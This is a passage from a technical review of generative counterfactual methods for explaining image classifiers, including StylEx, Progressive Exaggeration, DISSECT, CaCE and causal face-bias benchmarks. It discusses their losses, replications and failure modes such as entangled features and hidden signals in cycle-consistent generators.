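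On real classifiers, most of the selected coordinates had effects that were easy to describe. The project page for *Explaining in Style* lists the first four for a perceived-age classifier as skin pigmentation, eyebrow thickness, glasses and hair color. For cats and dogs they include an open mouth and dropped or pointed ears. For the DME classifier they include exudates (the deposits in the example above) and hemorrhages, both known signs of retinal disease. Lang and Mosseri (2022) write in *Introducing StylEx* that the method "explains a classifier, not reality", so the glasses are evidence of what the age classifier responds to, not of how people age. The same caution applies to later work with StylEx on eye photographs and chest X-rays. *Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)* notes that the method was not designed to infer causality.

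### Explaining a single image

The coordinates with the largest average effects may not matter for a particular photograph. For example, an investigator learns nothing by adding glasses to someone who already wears them. Lang and colleagues therefore offer two ways to choose attributes for a single image.

Independent selection tests each attribute separately on the image and returns the k attributes with the largest effects, each shown in its own edit. For one face, the five attributes that most affected perceived age differed from the ones with the largest average effects across the dataset.

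Subset selection looks for attributes that change the decision together. It applies the attribute with the largest effect, then the one with the largest further effect on the edited image, and continues until the predicted class flips. Testing every combination of ten attributes would take 1,024 trials, while this greedy search needs at most 55. Suppose a sick leaf has a "healthy" logit of −2.4, or a probability of 0.08, and three edits each raise the logit by 0.9. One edit brings the probability to 0.18, while all three, if their effects add up, bring it to 0.57 and flip the class. Lang and colleagues show a real leaf for which three attributes had small separate effects on the probability but changed the decision when combined.

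### How many predictions flip

To test whether a few attributes can change a classifier's decisions, Lang and colleagues took 1,000 random images for each classifier and measured how often its decision flipped when they changed up to ten attributes. They compared StylEx with two alternatives that used an ordinary StyleGAN2, trained without the classifier. One chose attributes with AttFind, and the other used Wu and colleagues' ranking, which selects the coordinates whose values differ most between images with different labels. The table begins with the classifiers for which training the GAN with the classifier made the most difference.

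| Classifier | Wu and colleagues' ranking, ordinary GAN | AttFind, ordinary GAN | StylEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina (DME) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Wild cat species | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy and sick plants | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Cats and dogs | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Perceived age | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Perceived gender | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |

For faces, nearly all the benefit comes from AttFind. Joint training raises the result for perceived gender from 82.7 to 83.2 percent, a difference of five images in 1,000, which is well within sampling error. Hair, beards and glasses are large and common enough for an ordinary GAN to reproduce, so a generator trained without the classifier already has controls for them.

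The methods in the first two columns differ in whether they observe a coordinate or set it. Wu and colleagues' ranking finds coordinates that vary with the label, but many of these apparently have little effect on the classifier when changed. AttFind changes a coordinate and measures the effect on the classifier.

In the retinal experiment, the generator trained without the classifier produced only images that the classifier classified as healthy. It had not learned to generate the signs of disease, so searching its coordinates could not have revealed them. The plant and wild cat classifiers also depend on details that an ordinary GAN may render poorly, such as spots on a leaf. Joint training therefore matters most when the classifier relies on details that an image can lack and still look realistic. Before a long training run, an investigator could check for this by reconstructing some images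 with an ordinary GAN and seeing whether the classifier's scores stay about the same.

The ordinary GAN in this comparison lacked both the classifier loss and the classifier's output as an input, so it is unclear which of the two was responsible for the gains. A low flip rate doesn't necessarily mean that an explanation is wrong. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing ten attributes flipped the classifier's decision on only a quarter of the images, but changing 40 flipped it on 94 percent.

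### Whether people see the same attribute

A coordinate is useful to a person only if its effect is recognizable and consistent across images. In the first part of their user study, Lang and colleagues showed people two animations of one coordinate's effect. They then asked which of two further animations showed the same change, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Classifier | Wu and colleagues' ranking | StylEx |
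|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 0.783 | 0.960 |
| Perceived age | 0.850 | 0.983 |
| Plants | 0.910 | 0.916 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.650 | 0.933 |

In the second part, other participants described the most prominent change in one to four words. For every StylEx coordinate except one, all the descriptions shared a word. This was true for fewer than half of the coordinates from Wu and colleagues' ranking.

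These results show that people can tell the coordinates apart, but they could match the animations even if a coordinate changed several attributes at once. A coordinate that always added glasses and wrinkles together would be just as easy to recognize. In the verbal part, participants were also asked to name only the most prominent attribute, so they would have had no reason to mention the wrinkles.

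People can also use the same word but disagree about which feature changed. On the project page, all six descriptions of one coordinate mention glasses, but some people saw them change in size and one saw them become narrower, while the page's label is "Add/Remove Glasses". For another coordinate, people wrote that a cat's ears lengthened, grew, puffed up or pricked. Those descriptions suggest different things about what the classifier uses.

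### Two replications

Google released a trained model for perceived age and a notebook that runs AttFind, but not the training code. Two teams tried to reproduce the work and presented their results at NeurIPS 2022.

Van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, rebuilt the networks in another framework, PyTorch, and loaded Google's trained weights into them. AttFind then found the same top four attributes for perceived age. For one face, however, the original paper reports a probability of 17 percent, but both the rebuilt classifier and the one in Google's notebook returned 39 percent.

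They also repeated the user study, with 30 people in each part. Participants identified the matching animation in 94 percent of cases for perceived gender and 97.8 percent for perceived age, close to the original figures. The age animations came from Google's supplementary material, so that result replicates the human judgments but not the image generation. In the verbal part, for eight of the ten coordinates, most participants used the same word.

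Training from scratch was much harder. Google's training had taken about a week on eight GPUs, so van de Geijn and colleagues used handwritten 8s and 9s at 32 by 32 pixels. Even then, the reconstruction loss often stopped falling. The converged model they show was trained with a faulty classifier that labeled everything an 8, so it effectively trained without a classifier. They ran out of time to test the original paper's main claim, that training with a classifier improves the StyleSpace.

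Van der Vleuten, Radusinović and colleagues (2022), in a paper with the same title, reimplemented the whole method and trained models on three datasets at reduced resolution. Their experiments, including a user study with 54 people, support the claims that the attributes are distinct, recognizable "to a certain degree" and sufficient to flip predictions. They say their lower image quality prevents a direct comparison with Google's results.

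Van der Vleuten and colleagues also measured the realism of the edited images with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images in a network's feature space. The distance grew with the number of attributes changed. If it takes ten changes to flip the classifier's decision, the flip may therefore depend on an image unlike any in the data.

### What a flip proves

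If changing one coordinate flips the prediction, that coordinate affects the output. Lang and colleagues describe AttFind's average as an estimate of an average causal effect, the average change in an outcome when someone sets the cause. This description is fair for the coordinate but, as with the α factors, not for every feature that changes with it.

For the predictor with logit 3x₁ and two features that have a correlation of 0.9, one generator might have a coordinate s₁ that moves only x₁ and a coordinate s₂ that moves only x₂. In another, increasing s₁ by 1 might raise x₁ by 1 and x₂ by 0.9, while s₂ moves only x₂. Both generators can reproduce every input exactly, so neither the reconstruction loss nor the classifier loss favors one over the other. AttFind selects s₁ in both cases, with the same effect on the logit and the same flip rate. But with the second generator, the investigator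 sees both features change and cannot tell that x₂ is irrelevant.

As with the β factors, s₂ would settle the question, because it moves x₂ without changing the output. But AttFind reports only coordinates with large effects, so the user never sees s₂. The search has already computed the effect of every coordinate, so also reporting some of the ineffective ones would take little extra work.

Attribute dependency, a measurement proposed by Wu and colleagues, could reveal some of the side effects. It measures how much the scores for other attributes change when a coordinate is moved far enough to change the target attribute's score by a set amount. In their experiments on gender, gray hair and lipstick, single StyleSpace coordinates disturbed other attributes less than the directions found by two earlier methods. Lang and colleagues' criteria of coherence, distinctness and effect on the output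 do not include such a check. Attribute dependency covers only attributes that have a classifier, and a gray-hair classifier may itself respond to wrinkles.

Another problem is that the same classifier is used both to guide the training and to test whether an edit succeeded. The generator can lower the classifier loss by drawing a visible lesion, but it could also add a faint texture that this particular classifier responds to. Chowdhury and colleagues saw their generator learn the second kind of edit. A viewer would then attribute the flip to whatever else had visibly changed. The rise from 0 to 100 percent on retinal images is therefore consistent with either explanation, though the top attributes resemble known signs of disease, which favors visible lesions. Testing the edits on a second classifier, such as one distilled from the first, would be a further check.

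A person has to name the attribute in a separate step. In van de Geijn and colleagues' verbal study, the researchers called one coordinate skin color, and participants described it with the words "bright" (37 percent), "skin" (30 percent) and "light" (27 percent). What an auditor does next could depend on the name, because an age classifier that responds to skin color may treat ethnic groups differently, while one that responds to lighting may need only better photographs.

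Some later methods automate the naming. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* searches StyleSpace for counterfactuals for four face classifiers and describes the changes with a fixed set of labeled attributes. In its examples, an older-looking face has whiter hair and less makeup. The set has no label for hair length, which limits the descriptions for the gender classifier.

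*Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2025) reverses StylEx's order. A vision-language model first lists named attributes, and a text-guided diffusion model then adds or removes each one while the investigator watches the classifier's score. This avoids training a GAN for every classifier, which Kazimi and colleagues consider one of StylEx's main drawbacks. In their study of a bird classifier, participants chose the correct attribute 88.4 percent of the time with this method, 76.5 percent with StylEx and 53 percent with a heatmap. The method also found that a collar made a classifier more likely to label an animal a dog, a shortcut absent from StylEx's published attributes for cats and dogs. But the two methods were applied to different classifiers, so it is unclear whether StylEx missed the shortcut or the classifier it explained didn't use collars.

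## Progressive Exaggeration and DISSECT: generating images to a requested classifier score

In *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* (Singla, Pollack and colleagues, 2019), the investigator picks a score, and the generator produces a version of the image that the classifier would give that score. Requesting 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and so on for one chest X-ray gives a row of images. If the heart grows along the row, the classifier may be responding to heart size. With StylEx, the investigator instead moves a coordinate and then reads off the new score. Progressive Exaggeration handles classifiers with two classes and, like StylEx, needs their probabilities and input gradients.

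### The four losses

An encoder E turns the image x into a code. The generator G receives the code and the requested score, rounded to one of a fixed number of bins, such as ten bins of width 0.1. Here c is the requested bin, c₀ is the bin that contains the original image's score, and x_c = G(E(x), c) is the edited image. Training combines four losses.

The classifier-agreement loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the requested probability p and the probability f(x_c) that the classifier returns:

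p · log( p / f(x_c) ) + (1 − p) · log( (1 − p) / (1 − f(x_c)) ).

If the investigator requests 0.9 and the classifier returns 0.5, the loss is 0.37.

The reconstruction loss, ‖x − G(E(x), c₀)‖₁, is low when the generator returns the image x unchanged given the score c₀ that x already has. The cycle-consistency loss, ‖x − G(E(x_c), c₀)‖₁, is low when the generator turns the edited image x_c back into x given c₀.

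The last is a GAN loss. The discriminator receives an image and a bin, and learns to distinguish real images whose scores fall in that bin from images generated with that bin as the target.

Singla and colleagues give the reconstruction and cycle losses a weight of 100 and the other two a weight of 1. When they set the first two weights to zero for a perceived-age classifier, none of the generated faces passed a face-recognition check as the same person. With both weights at 100, 72 percent passed.

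Progressive Exaggeration also explained a classifier for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, and measured the hearts in the generated X-rays with a separate segmentation network. Average heart size rose with the requested score, as one would expect if the classifier uses heart size. The hearts could also grow if the classifier relied on something else that accompanies the disease, because real X-rays with high scores show larger hearts and the GAN loss rewards the generator for imitating them.

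### Why a single path mixes features

The predictor with logit 3x₁, which ignores the correlated feature x₂, shows how this happens. A request for a logit of 3 forces x₁ to become 1. Real inputs with that logit have an average x₂ of 0.9, so the discriminator can detect generated inputs in which x₂ hasn't changed. The generator avoids detection by moving x₂ by 0.9 for every unit it moves x₁. It can still undo the edit exactly. If the bins are narrow, the original score determines the original x₁, and therefore how far to move x₂ back.

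Moving both features therefore minimizes all four losses. If x₂ stayed fixed, the GAN loss would be higher and the other three would be just as low. The path has the direction (1, 0.9), the same as the α direction in the method of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, and has the same defect.

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, found this fault in the GAN loss when they adapted the method to audit melanoma classifiers. They point out that a discriminator given the requested score may encourage changes that do not alter the classifier's output. Their discriminator receives only the image and compares it with real images of any score. This removes the direct reward for resembling high-scoring images, but some pressure to move correlated features together remains, because an input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 is improbable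 at any requested score and a good discriminator will detect it. DeGrave and colleagues note that their generators may entangle skin tone with lighting.

A single path also mixes the features that a classifier does use. Suppose the logit is 2x₁ + 2x₂ and the two features are independent. Raising either feature by 2 would increase the logit by 4. But real inputs with a logit 4 higher have, on average, one more unit of each feature, so the path raises both by 1. The investigator sees a blended change and cannot tell whether the classifier relies on both parts.

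When either of two features is enough on its own, the path can instead leave one out. If a classifier accepts images with a red object or a cyan floor, a generator can meet every request for a high score by painting the object red, without revealing that the floor matters.

### A smile classifier with a gender bias

To test whether the method reveals a bias, Singla and colleagues trained two smile classifiers on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. Every smiling face in the first classifier's training data was male, while the second classifier's data were balanced. They then used a separate gender classifier to measure how often the edited face had a different gender from the original.

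| Smile classifier | Gender changed, "smiling" requested | Gender changed, "not smiling" requested |
|---|---|---|
| Biased training data | 12% | 35% |
| Balanced training data | 7% | 8% |

The contrast is good evidence that the pictures depend on the classifier and not just on what faces look like. But Singla and colleagues don't say whether both generators learned from the same images, which weakens the evidence because, as they warn, a GAN trained on biased data will reproduce the bias. They also did not measure how much the first classifier used gender, so we don't know what percentage a faithful explanation should have produced.

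Crowd workers mostly missed the bias. When they saw edits for the biased classifier, they voted that gender was changing along with the smile for only 12.5 percent of the images. The bias was easier to see next to the edits for the balanced classifier, but an auditor would not normally have a second, unbiased classifier for comparison.

### Several controls and a disentangler

*DISSECT* (Ghandeharioun et al., 2021) extends Progressive Exaggeration from one path to K. The generator receives the image, the requested score and an index k that selects a path, and each path is meant to reach the score by changing something different in the image. For a skin-lesion classifier, one path might make the border jagged and another might add a second color.

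Nothing in the four losses prevents all K controls from making the same change. DISSECT therefore adds a disentangler, a network R that compares two images and predicts which control turned the first into the second. If x̄ is the image that control k produces from x, and x̃ is the result of using the same control to return to the original score, the additional loss is

L_r = CE(k, R(x, x̄)) + CE(k, R(x̄, x̃)),

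where CE is the cross-entropy, which is low when R gives the correct control a high probability. Nobody has to label any concepts. Training adjusts both R and the generator to reduce L_r, so the two networks cooperate, whereas the generator and the discriminator compete.

The main text of *DISSECT* describes a discriminator that takes only the image as input, but the appendix builds on the version that also takes the requested score. It is therefore unclear how strongly the GAN loss in the experiments favored correlated changes.

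### Three experiments

Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared DISSECT with the original Progressive Exaggeration and with a version that has K controls but no disentangler. They also adapted several VAEs designed to separate factors, adding a term that rewards influence on the classifier.

They measured influence mainly by the correlation between the requested and actual scores, and by the share of generated images on the requested side of the classifier's decision threshold. To measure distinctness, they then trained a new network to identify which control produced each edit. Its recall, the share of edits for which it picks out the right control, is more informative than its accuracy, because answering "no" for every control is usually correct. On the skin images, for example, one of the VAEs had an accuracy of 85.1 percent with a recall of zero.

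The first experiment used 3D Shapes, a dataset of 480,000 computer-generated pictures of an object in a room. The classifier detected whether the object was red or the floor was cyan, so the features it relied on were known in advance. Progressive Exaggeration changed only one of these colors. A version with two controls but no disentangler made the same change with both. In DISSECT, one control changed the object's color and the other changed the floor's.

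For the second experiment, the researchers created SynthDerm, a set of more than 2,600 synthetic skin images, each 64 by 64 pixels. A program varied the skin tone, the lesion's shape, size and position, and the presence of surgical markings. A lesion counted as melanoma if it was asymmetrical, had jagged borders, had several colors, or was too large for a 40-by-40-pixel square. Surgical markings were more common on melanomas but were not part of the definition. They imitate dermatologists' pen marks, which have misled a melanoma classifier. DISSECT had five controls in this experiment.

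In the third, the researchers selected CelebA photographs so that every smiling face had blond hair or bangs and every other face had dark hair and no bangs. They trained a smile classifier on these photographs and gave DISSECT two controls. One mainly turned the hair blond, and the other added bangs. Without the disentangler, both controls again ended up making the same change.

| Dataset | Requested side of threshold: single path | K controls, no disentangler | DISSECT | Recall of control: no disentangler | DISSECT |
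|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes | 98.4% | 99.7% | 98.7% | 30.3% | 100% |
| SynthDerm | 80.7% | 95.3% | 97.8% | 0.7% | 74.6% |
| CelebA | 99.2% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 15.2% | 96.1% |

The disentangler made the controls much easier to tell apart and barely reduced their influence. The CelebA result is also fairly convincing evidence of what the classifier relies on, because hair predicted the label perfectly in its training data and editing the hair almost always changed its output. However, the researchers knew they had planted two biases and set K to 2. If the classifier also used the mouth, no control was left to represent it. An auditor who doesn't know how many features the classifier uses can't choose K this way.

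### Whether DISSECT isolated the surgical markings

Ghandeharioun and colleagues report that DISSECT identified surgical markings as a spurious influence on the SynthDerm classifier. Their appendix lists the five controls as color, diameter, asymmetry, border, and "Surgical markings and color", so the planted cue appeared only in combination with color. The fifth control put 97.9 percent of its images on the requested side of the threshold, but the color change alone might account for all of them, because in SynthDerm a lesion with several colors is a melanoma by definition.

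It is also unclear whether the classifier used the markings. The lesion's shape, colors and size completely determine the label, so a classifier could learn the task while ignoring the markings. This would be easy to check, because SynthDerm's program could draw the same lesion with and without markings, and any difference in the classifier's score would be due to them. The paper reports no such comparison, so the experiment shows that DISSECT can draw the markings when it raises the score, but not that they help raise it.

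### Joint training and the classifier's reasoning

According to *DISSECT*, joint training ties the generated sequences to how the classifier makes its decisions. Training clearly has to involve the classifier in some way. As Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) explain in *GANterfactual*, an ordinary translation network learns to turn images of one class into images of the other without using the classifier, so it may change features that define the class but that the classifier does not use. They therefore add a classifier loss to their own network.

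But that loss, like StylEx's, constrains only the classifier's output. It ensures that an edit contains something the classifier responds to, but only the other losses constrain what else the edit changes.

The disentangler doesn't fill this gap, because it never sees the classifier's score. Ghandeharioun and colleagues varied its weight on CelebA and kept the other weights fixed:

| Weight of L_r | Correlation of requested and actual scores | Requested side of threshold | Recall of control |
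|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 99.5% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 99.4% | 82% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 99.2% | 96% |
| 10 | 0.04 | 52.1% | 97% |
| 100 | 0.21 | 59.8% | 98% |

At a weight of 10, the controls were just as distinct but had almost no influence on the classifier. One of the adapted VAEs had the same problem on 3D Shapes: its controls had perfect recall but never produced an image that the classifier accepted as correctly colored. Joint training therefore guarantees influence only when the weights are balanced. The researchers chose the disentangler's weight partly by looking at the generated images, though a bad choice would have shown up in the measured influence.

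A harder problem is that controls can be both influential and distinct without corresponding to separate features. Suppose a smile classifier has the logit 3x₁, where x₁ is the width of the smile, and ignores x₂, the brightness of the background, which is independent of x₁. One control raises x₁ by 1 and slightly brightens the background. The other raises x₁ by 1 and slightly darkens it. Both increase the logit by 3, both are reversible, and the disentangler can tell them apart by the background. An investigator might conclude that the classifier has two reasons for its decision, one of which is a bright background. This is the usual limit on separating factors without labels, except that here the feature that distinguishes the controls can be one the classifier doesn't use. The investigator could find the mistake by comparing the two controls' images at the same requested score, because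 they would differ only in brightness.

Something similar happened on 3D Shapes when the investigators asked for the opposite change, from correctly colored to incorrectly colored. For a picture with a red object and a floor that was not cyan, one control turned the object orange and the other turned it violet. These edits look different but change the same feature. When the object was red and the floor was cyan, both colors had to change, and each control changed them to a different pair of colors. In both cases the two controls' edits could be told apart, so the disentangler did not penalize them.

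Ghandeharioun and colleagues do not claim that every concept will be meaningful or that DISSECT will find every bias, and they suggest studies with human viewers as a next step. Someone would still have to change each feature separately, as DeGrave and colleagues did for one attribute by shifting the colors of real skin images.

### Hidden signals in cycle-consistent generators

The cycle-consistency loss can also cause a problem that viewers cannot see. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained a pair of networks, called a CycleGAN, to translate between aerial photographs and maps, using about 1,000 of each. One network turned a photograph into a map, the other turned the map back into a photograph, and the cycle-consistency loss penalized any difference from the original photograph.

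The reconstructions were suspiciously accurate. In one case, the second network exactly restored a pattern of black dots on a white roof in the original photograph, although the map showed solid gray there. When the researchers increased the map's local contrast, they found fine variation in areas that had looked blank. The first network had encoded the photograph's details in this faint pattern, and the second had learned to decode it.

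Chu and colleagues added noise to the maps to characterize the pattern. Random noise with a standard deviation of about three brightness levels out of 256 raised the reconstruction error nearly to its maximum, and JPEG compression also destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly between neighboring pixels had little effect. Most of the information was therefore in tiny, rapid variations across pixels, not in the visible map.

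They attribute the result to photographs containing more detail than maps. Many photographs correspond to the same map, so the map's visible content cannot specify which photograph to restore. They also compare the training to an adversarial attack in which the second network becomes steadily easier to attack. By adding a faint signal to almost any map, they could make that network produce any photograph they chose. *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (2019) reports the same problem in other cycle-consistent models.

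Progressive Exaggeration, DISSECT and GANterfactual all use a cycle-consistency loss. The mismatch should usually be smaller for them because the original and edited images are of the same kind, but it does not disappear. If the generator removes an irregular patch of color to make a lesion look benign, the cycle loss requires it to restore that exact patch from the edited image, where the patch is no longer visible. The generator could do so by encoding the patch as a faint pattern in the edited image.

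Such a pattern could mislead an investigator. The classifier might respond to it instead of the visible edit, as with StylEx. In DISSECT, the generator could also encode the active control in a pattern that the disentangler detects, so that controls with nearly identical visible effects would count as distinct. The network later used to measure distinctness learns from the same generated images, so it could pick up the same pattern.

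No published work appears to have tested an explanation generator for hidden signals, and neither Singla and colleagues nor Ghandeharioun and colleagues report such a test. DISSECT's stability measure adds noise to the original image before the edit, so it doesn't test for a pattern that the edit introduces. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also trained new classifiers on generated images alone and tested them on real ones, with an accuracy of 81.0 percent on SynthDerm and 91.9 percent on CelebA. Classifiers that had learned only an artificial pattern would probably have done much worse, so these results are some evidence that the visible content carries the class. They don't provide comparable evidence about the signals that separate one control from another.

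Chu and colleagues' noise test would be easy to apply here. An investigator could add faint noise to each edited image, or blur it slightly, and check whether the classifier's score, the disentangler's prediction and the reconstruction stay about the same. A large drop in the score would suggest that something other than the visible change had moved it. A classifier that is sensitive to noise in general would also show a drop, so real images need the same test for comparison.

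Lowering the weight of the cycle loss weakens the incentive to encode hidden details. DeGrave and colleagues lowered it from 100 to 3, though they did so to make the edits large enough to see. For synthetic microscope images, *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) uses a filter between the two networks to remove rapid variations. The same filter could go between an explanation generator and the classifier, as long as the classifier does not depend on fine texture.

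## Experiments that separate attributes which usually occur together

DISSECT's controls could be named only after someone looked at the images, and one control changed both surgical markings and color. The alternative is to start from a list of named attributes, such as hair length or the presence of a car, and estimate the effect of each on the predictor's output. This requires labels for the attributes but no gradients, because the generator learns from the labels rather than from the predictor.

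### The causal concept effect

*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bicycle classifier. Cars and bicycles have a correlation of 0.8 in its training photographs, but the classifier ignores cars, so editing them out barely changes its output. An explanation method based on correlation may still identify cars as a reason for the label "bicycle".

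They treat an image as the product of a generating process, I = g(C₀, C₁, …, C_k, ε), where each C is a concept that is present (1) or absent (0) and ε stands for all other variation. The causal concept effect of C₀ on a classifier f is

CaCE(C₀, f) = E[ f(I) | do(C₀ = 1) ] − E[ f(I) | do(C₀ = 0) ].

As with information flow, "do" marks a value that someone sets, and opposite effects on different images cancel out. The other concepts keep their values, which assumes that one concept can change alone. This assumption fails for mutually exclusive concepts.

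Removing the two "do" operators gives the correlational counterpart, which Goyal and colleagues call ConExp. It is the average output for images that have the concept minus the average for images that don't. In the two-feature example, where the logit is 3x₁, comparing x₂ = 1 with x₂ = −1 gives a ConExp of 5.4 and a causal effect of zero.

Goyal and colleagues approximate the "do" operator on images with a conditional VAE whose encoder and decoder both receive the class label and the concept label. They estimate the effect in two ways. In the first, they decode a random code z twice, once with the concept present and once with it absent, keeping the class label fixed, and average the difference in the classifier's scores over many codes. In the second, they encode a real image, flip the concept label, decode, and compare the classifier's scores for the result and the original image. Both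 methods need the classifier's scores, but not its gradients, weights or activations.

### Tests with a known effect

Goyal and colleagues built several datasets in which they could redraw each image with only the concept changed to calculate its true effect. One contained horizontal and vertical bars, colored red or green, where the class was the orientation and the concept was the color. Another contained photographs of bathrooms and showers, and the concept was an object pasted into the scene. They varied how often the concept appeared in each class and trained a new classifier each time.

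They also calculated a score from TCAV, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. TCAV finds a direction in the classifier's activations that separates images with the concept from images without it. The score is the share of a class's images for which a small step in that direction would raise the classifier's output for that class.

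| Images with the concept, by class | True effect | Decoder only | Encoder and decoder | ConExp | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars, 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Bars, 98% and 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Bars, 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rooms, 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
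| Rooms, 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Rooms, 95% and 5% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Rooms, 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Averaged over the eight rows, the decoder-only estimate is off by 0.03, ConExp by 0.25 and TCAV by 0.52. The comparison is a little unfair to TCAV, which counts the images for which the classifier's output responds, not how strongly it responds. But its score of 0.76 for a color the classifier ignores is still misleading.

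The first row shows that ConExp's error comes from the correlation between color and orientation in the dataset. The classifier responds only to orientation, but 60 percent of red bars are horizontal, compared with 40 percent of green ones, so its average outputs for red and green differ by about 0.2. This difference can be calculated from the dataset before any model is trained.

The estimate that starts from real images is much less accurate. It is off by 0.20 on average, nearly always too low, and for rooms with the strongest bias it is further from the truth than ConExp. Goyal and colleagues don't explain this. One possible cause is that the method compares a real photograph with a decoded one, so anything the decoder blurs or drops also affects the difference.

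The results were similar for colored handwritten digits, where the largest possible effect is 0.2. As the researchers weakened the link between digit and color, the true effect fell from 0.094 to 0.058. The decoder-only estimate stayed within 0.003 of the true value, while ConExp and TCAV were too high by about 0.06 to 0.08.

The true effect was unknown for a gender classifier trained on CelebA faces, so Goyal and colleagues used edits from another generator, StarGAN, to approximate it. When 99 percent of the women and 1 percent of the men in the training data were blond, the estimated effect of blond hair was 0.52 with StarGAN, 0.59 with the decoder-only method and 0.75 with ConExp. This is weaker evidence than the tests on bars and rooms, because both generators could change something else along with the hair.

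### Which correlations the generator removes

The decoder-only method did well partly because of how the researchers built the tests. The concept was correlated with the class, and the generator received the class label. Suppose a conditional generator fits the data exactly and its random codes are independent of the labels. The images it produces for a given class L and concept value C then have the same distribution as the real images with those labels, so the classifier's average score is the same for both. The estimated effect is therefore

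E[ f(I) | C = 1, L ] − E[ f(I) | C = 0, L ],

which is just ConExp calculated within each class. It removes the correlation between concept and class. But if blond women in the data wear more makeup than other women, the generator will add makeup along with blond hair, and the estimate will credit the hair with the effect of both. In the two-feature example, a generator that receives only x₂ as a label gives an effect of 5.4, no better than ConExp. One that also receives x₁ gives zero.

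Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their VAE might draw cars when asked for bicycles, and they propose two checks. The first uses the class itself as the concept, which should have a large effect. The second adds a random dummy concept, which should have no effect. On the colored digits the effects were 0.152 and 0.003, so the generator passed both checks. They warn that passing does not prove an estimate correct. The second check is also easy to pass, because the dummy is independent of everything else and so can't reveal whether changing one attribute also changes another that is correlated with it.

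In later methods, too, editing one attribute can change others. *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces* (Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues, 2022) uses a pretrained generator to edit images and splits an attribute's effect into two probabilities. Necessity is the probability that a positive output turns negative when the attribute is removed, and sufficiency is the probability that a negative output turns positive when it is added. The edits also shift other attributes, which the paper presents as a sign of realism. But if making a face balder also makes it look older, a classifier that responds only to age will seem to use baldness.

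*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) adds a causal model of how the concepts affect one another, and an expert can remove any link in it that looks spurious. The generator still learns from observed data and, according to the paper, is "not guaranteed to isolate concepts as intended". The way to check whether it has isolated them is to look at the images.

### Faces that differ in one attribute

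Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, replaced this visual check with systematic human ratings. They started from a 2018 audit in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that classify faces as male or female. On photographs of members of six national parliaments in Scandinavia and Africa, the systems made far more errors on dark-skinned women than on any other group. Buolamwini and Gebru conjectured that the algorithms performed differently because of gender and skin color.

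The photographs can't settle this, because hair length varies with skin tone in them. Almost none of the light-skinned women had short hair, and very few men of any skin tone had long hair. A classifier that uses short hair to identify men would therefore make more errors on the dark-skinned women, even if it ignored skin tone.

Balakrishnan and colleagues generated faces in which these attributes varied separately. They drew 5,000 random faces from StyleGAN2 and had people rate each one for gender, skin color, hair length, age, facial hair, makeup and smiling. For each attribute, they fitted a linear model that predicts the rating from the face's latent code. The model's weight vector n is the direction in which the predicted attribute rises fastest. They mostly avoided classifiers for the rating step because a classifier's biases would affect these directions.

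These directions overlap, so when the researchers shortened the hair by moving along its weight vector, the faces also became more masculine. A step along a direction v changes the predicted value of attribute k by n_k · v, where n_k is the attribute's weight vector. Changing only the intended attribute therefore requires a v for which this product is zero for every other attribute. In two dimensions, let the weight vector for hair length be (1, 0) and the one for gender be (0.6, 0.8). A step along (1, 0) changes the gender score by 0.6, while a step along (0.64, −0.48) leaves it unchanged and changes the hair score by 0.64.

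In the examples that Balakrishnan and colleagues show, the correction removed the unwanted change in gender. Taken literally, however, the pseudocode in their supplement protects only the attributes that come earlier in the list, so with two attributes it corrects the second direction and leaves the first unchanged. If the code that made the faces worked the same way, the remaining unwanted changes would depend on the order of the attributes.

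From each of 1,000 starting points, the researchers generated eight faces, one for each combination of light or dark skin, short or longer hair, and male or female appearance. They call each grid of eight faces a transect.

### Human raters as the measure of the edit

No method of this kind changes exactly what it should, so Balakrishnan and colleagues also had people rate all 8,000 generated faces. Five people rated each of the 13,000 images, including the first 5,000, on the seven attributes and on how fake it looked. The 520,000 ratings cost 1.2 cents each, about $6,240 in total, and took about ten hours to collect. The raters agreed fairly well, with the standard deviation of the five ratings typically about a tenth of the scale for most attributes.

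The analysis used these ratings, not the values the generator was supposed to produce. Raters saw some faces meant to look female as male, and for those faces "male" counted as the correct answer. The researchers then removed faces that looked fake or fell between the two categories for gender, skin color or hair length, which left 5,713 of the 8,000. They also removed children and teenagers to match the parliamentarians, which left 5,335.

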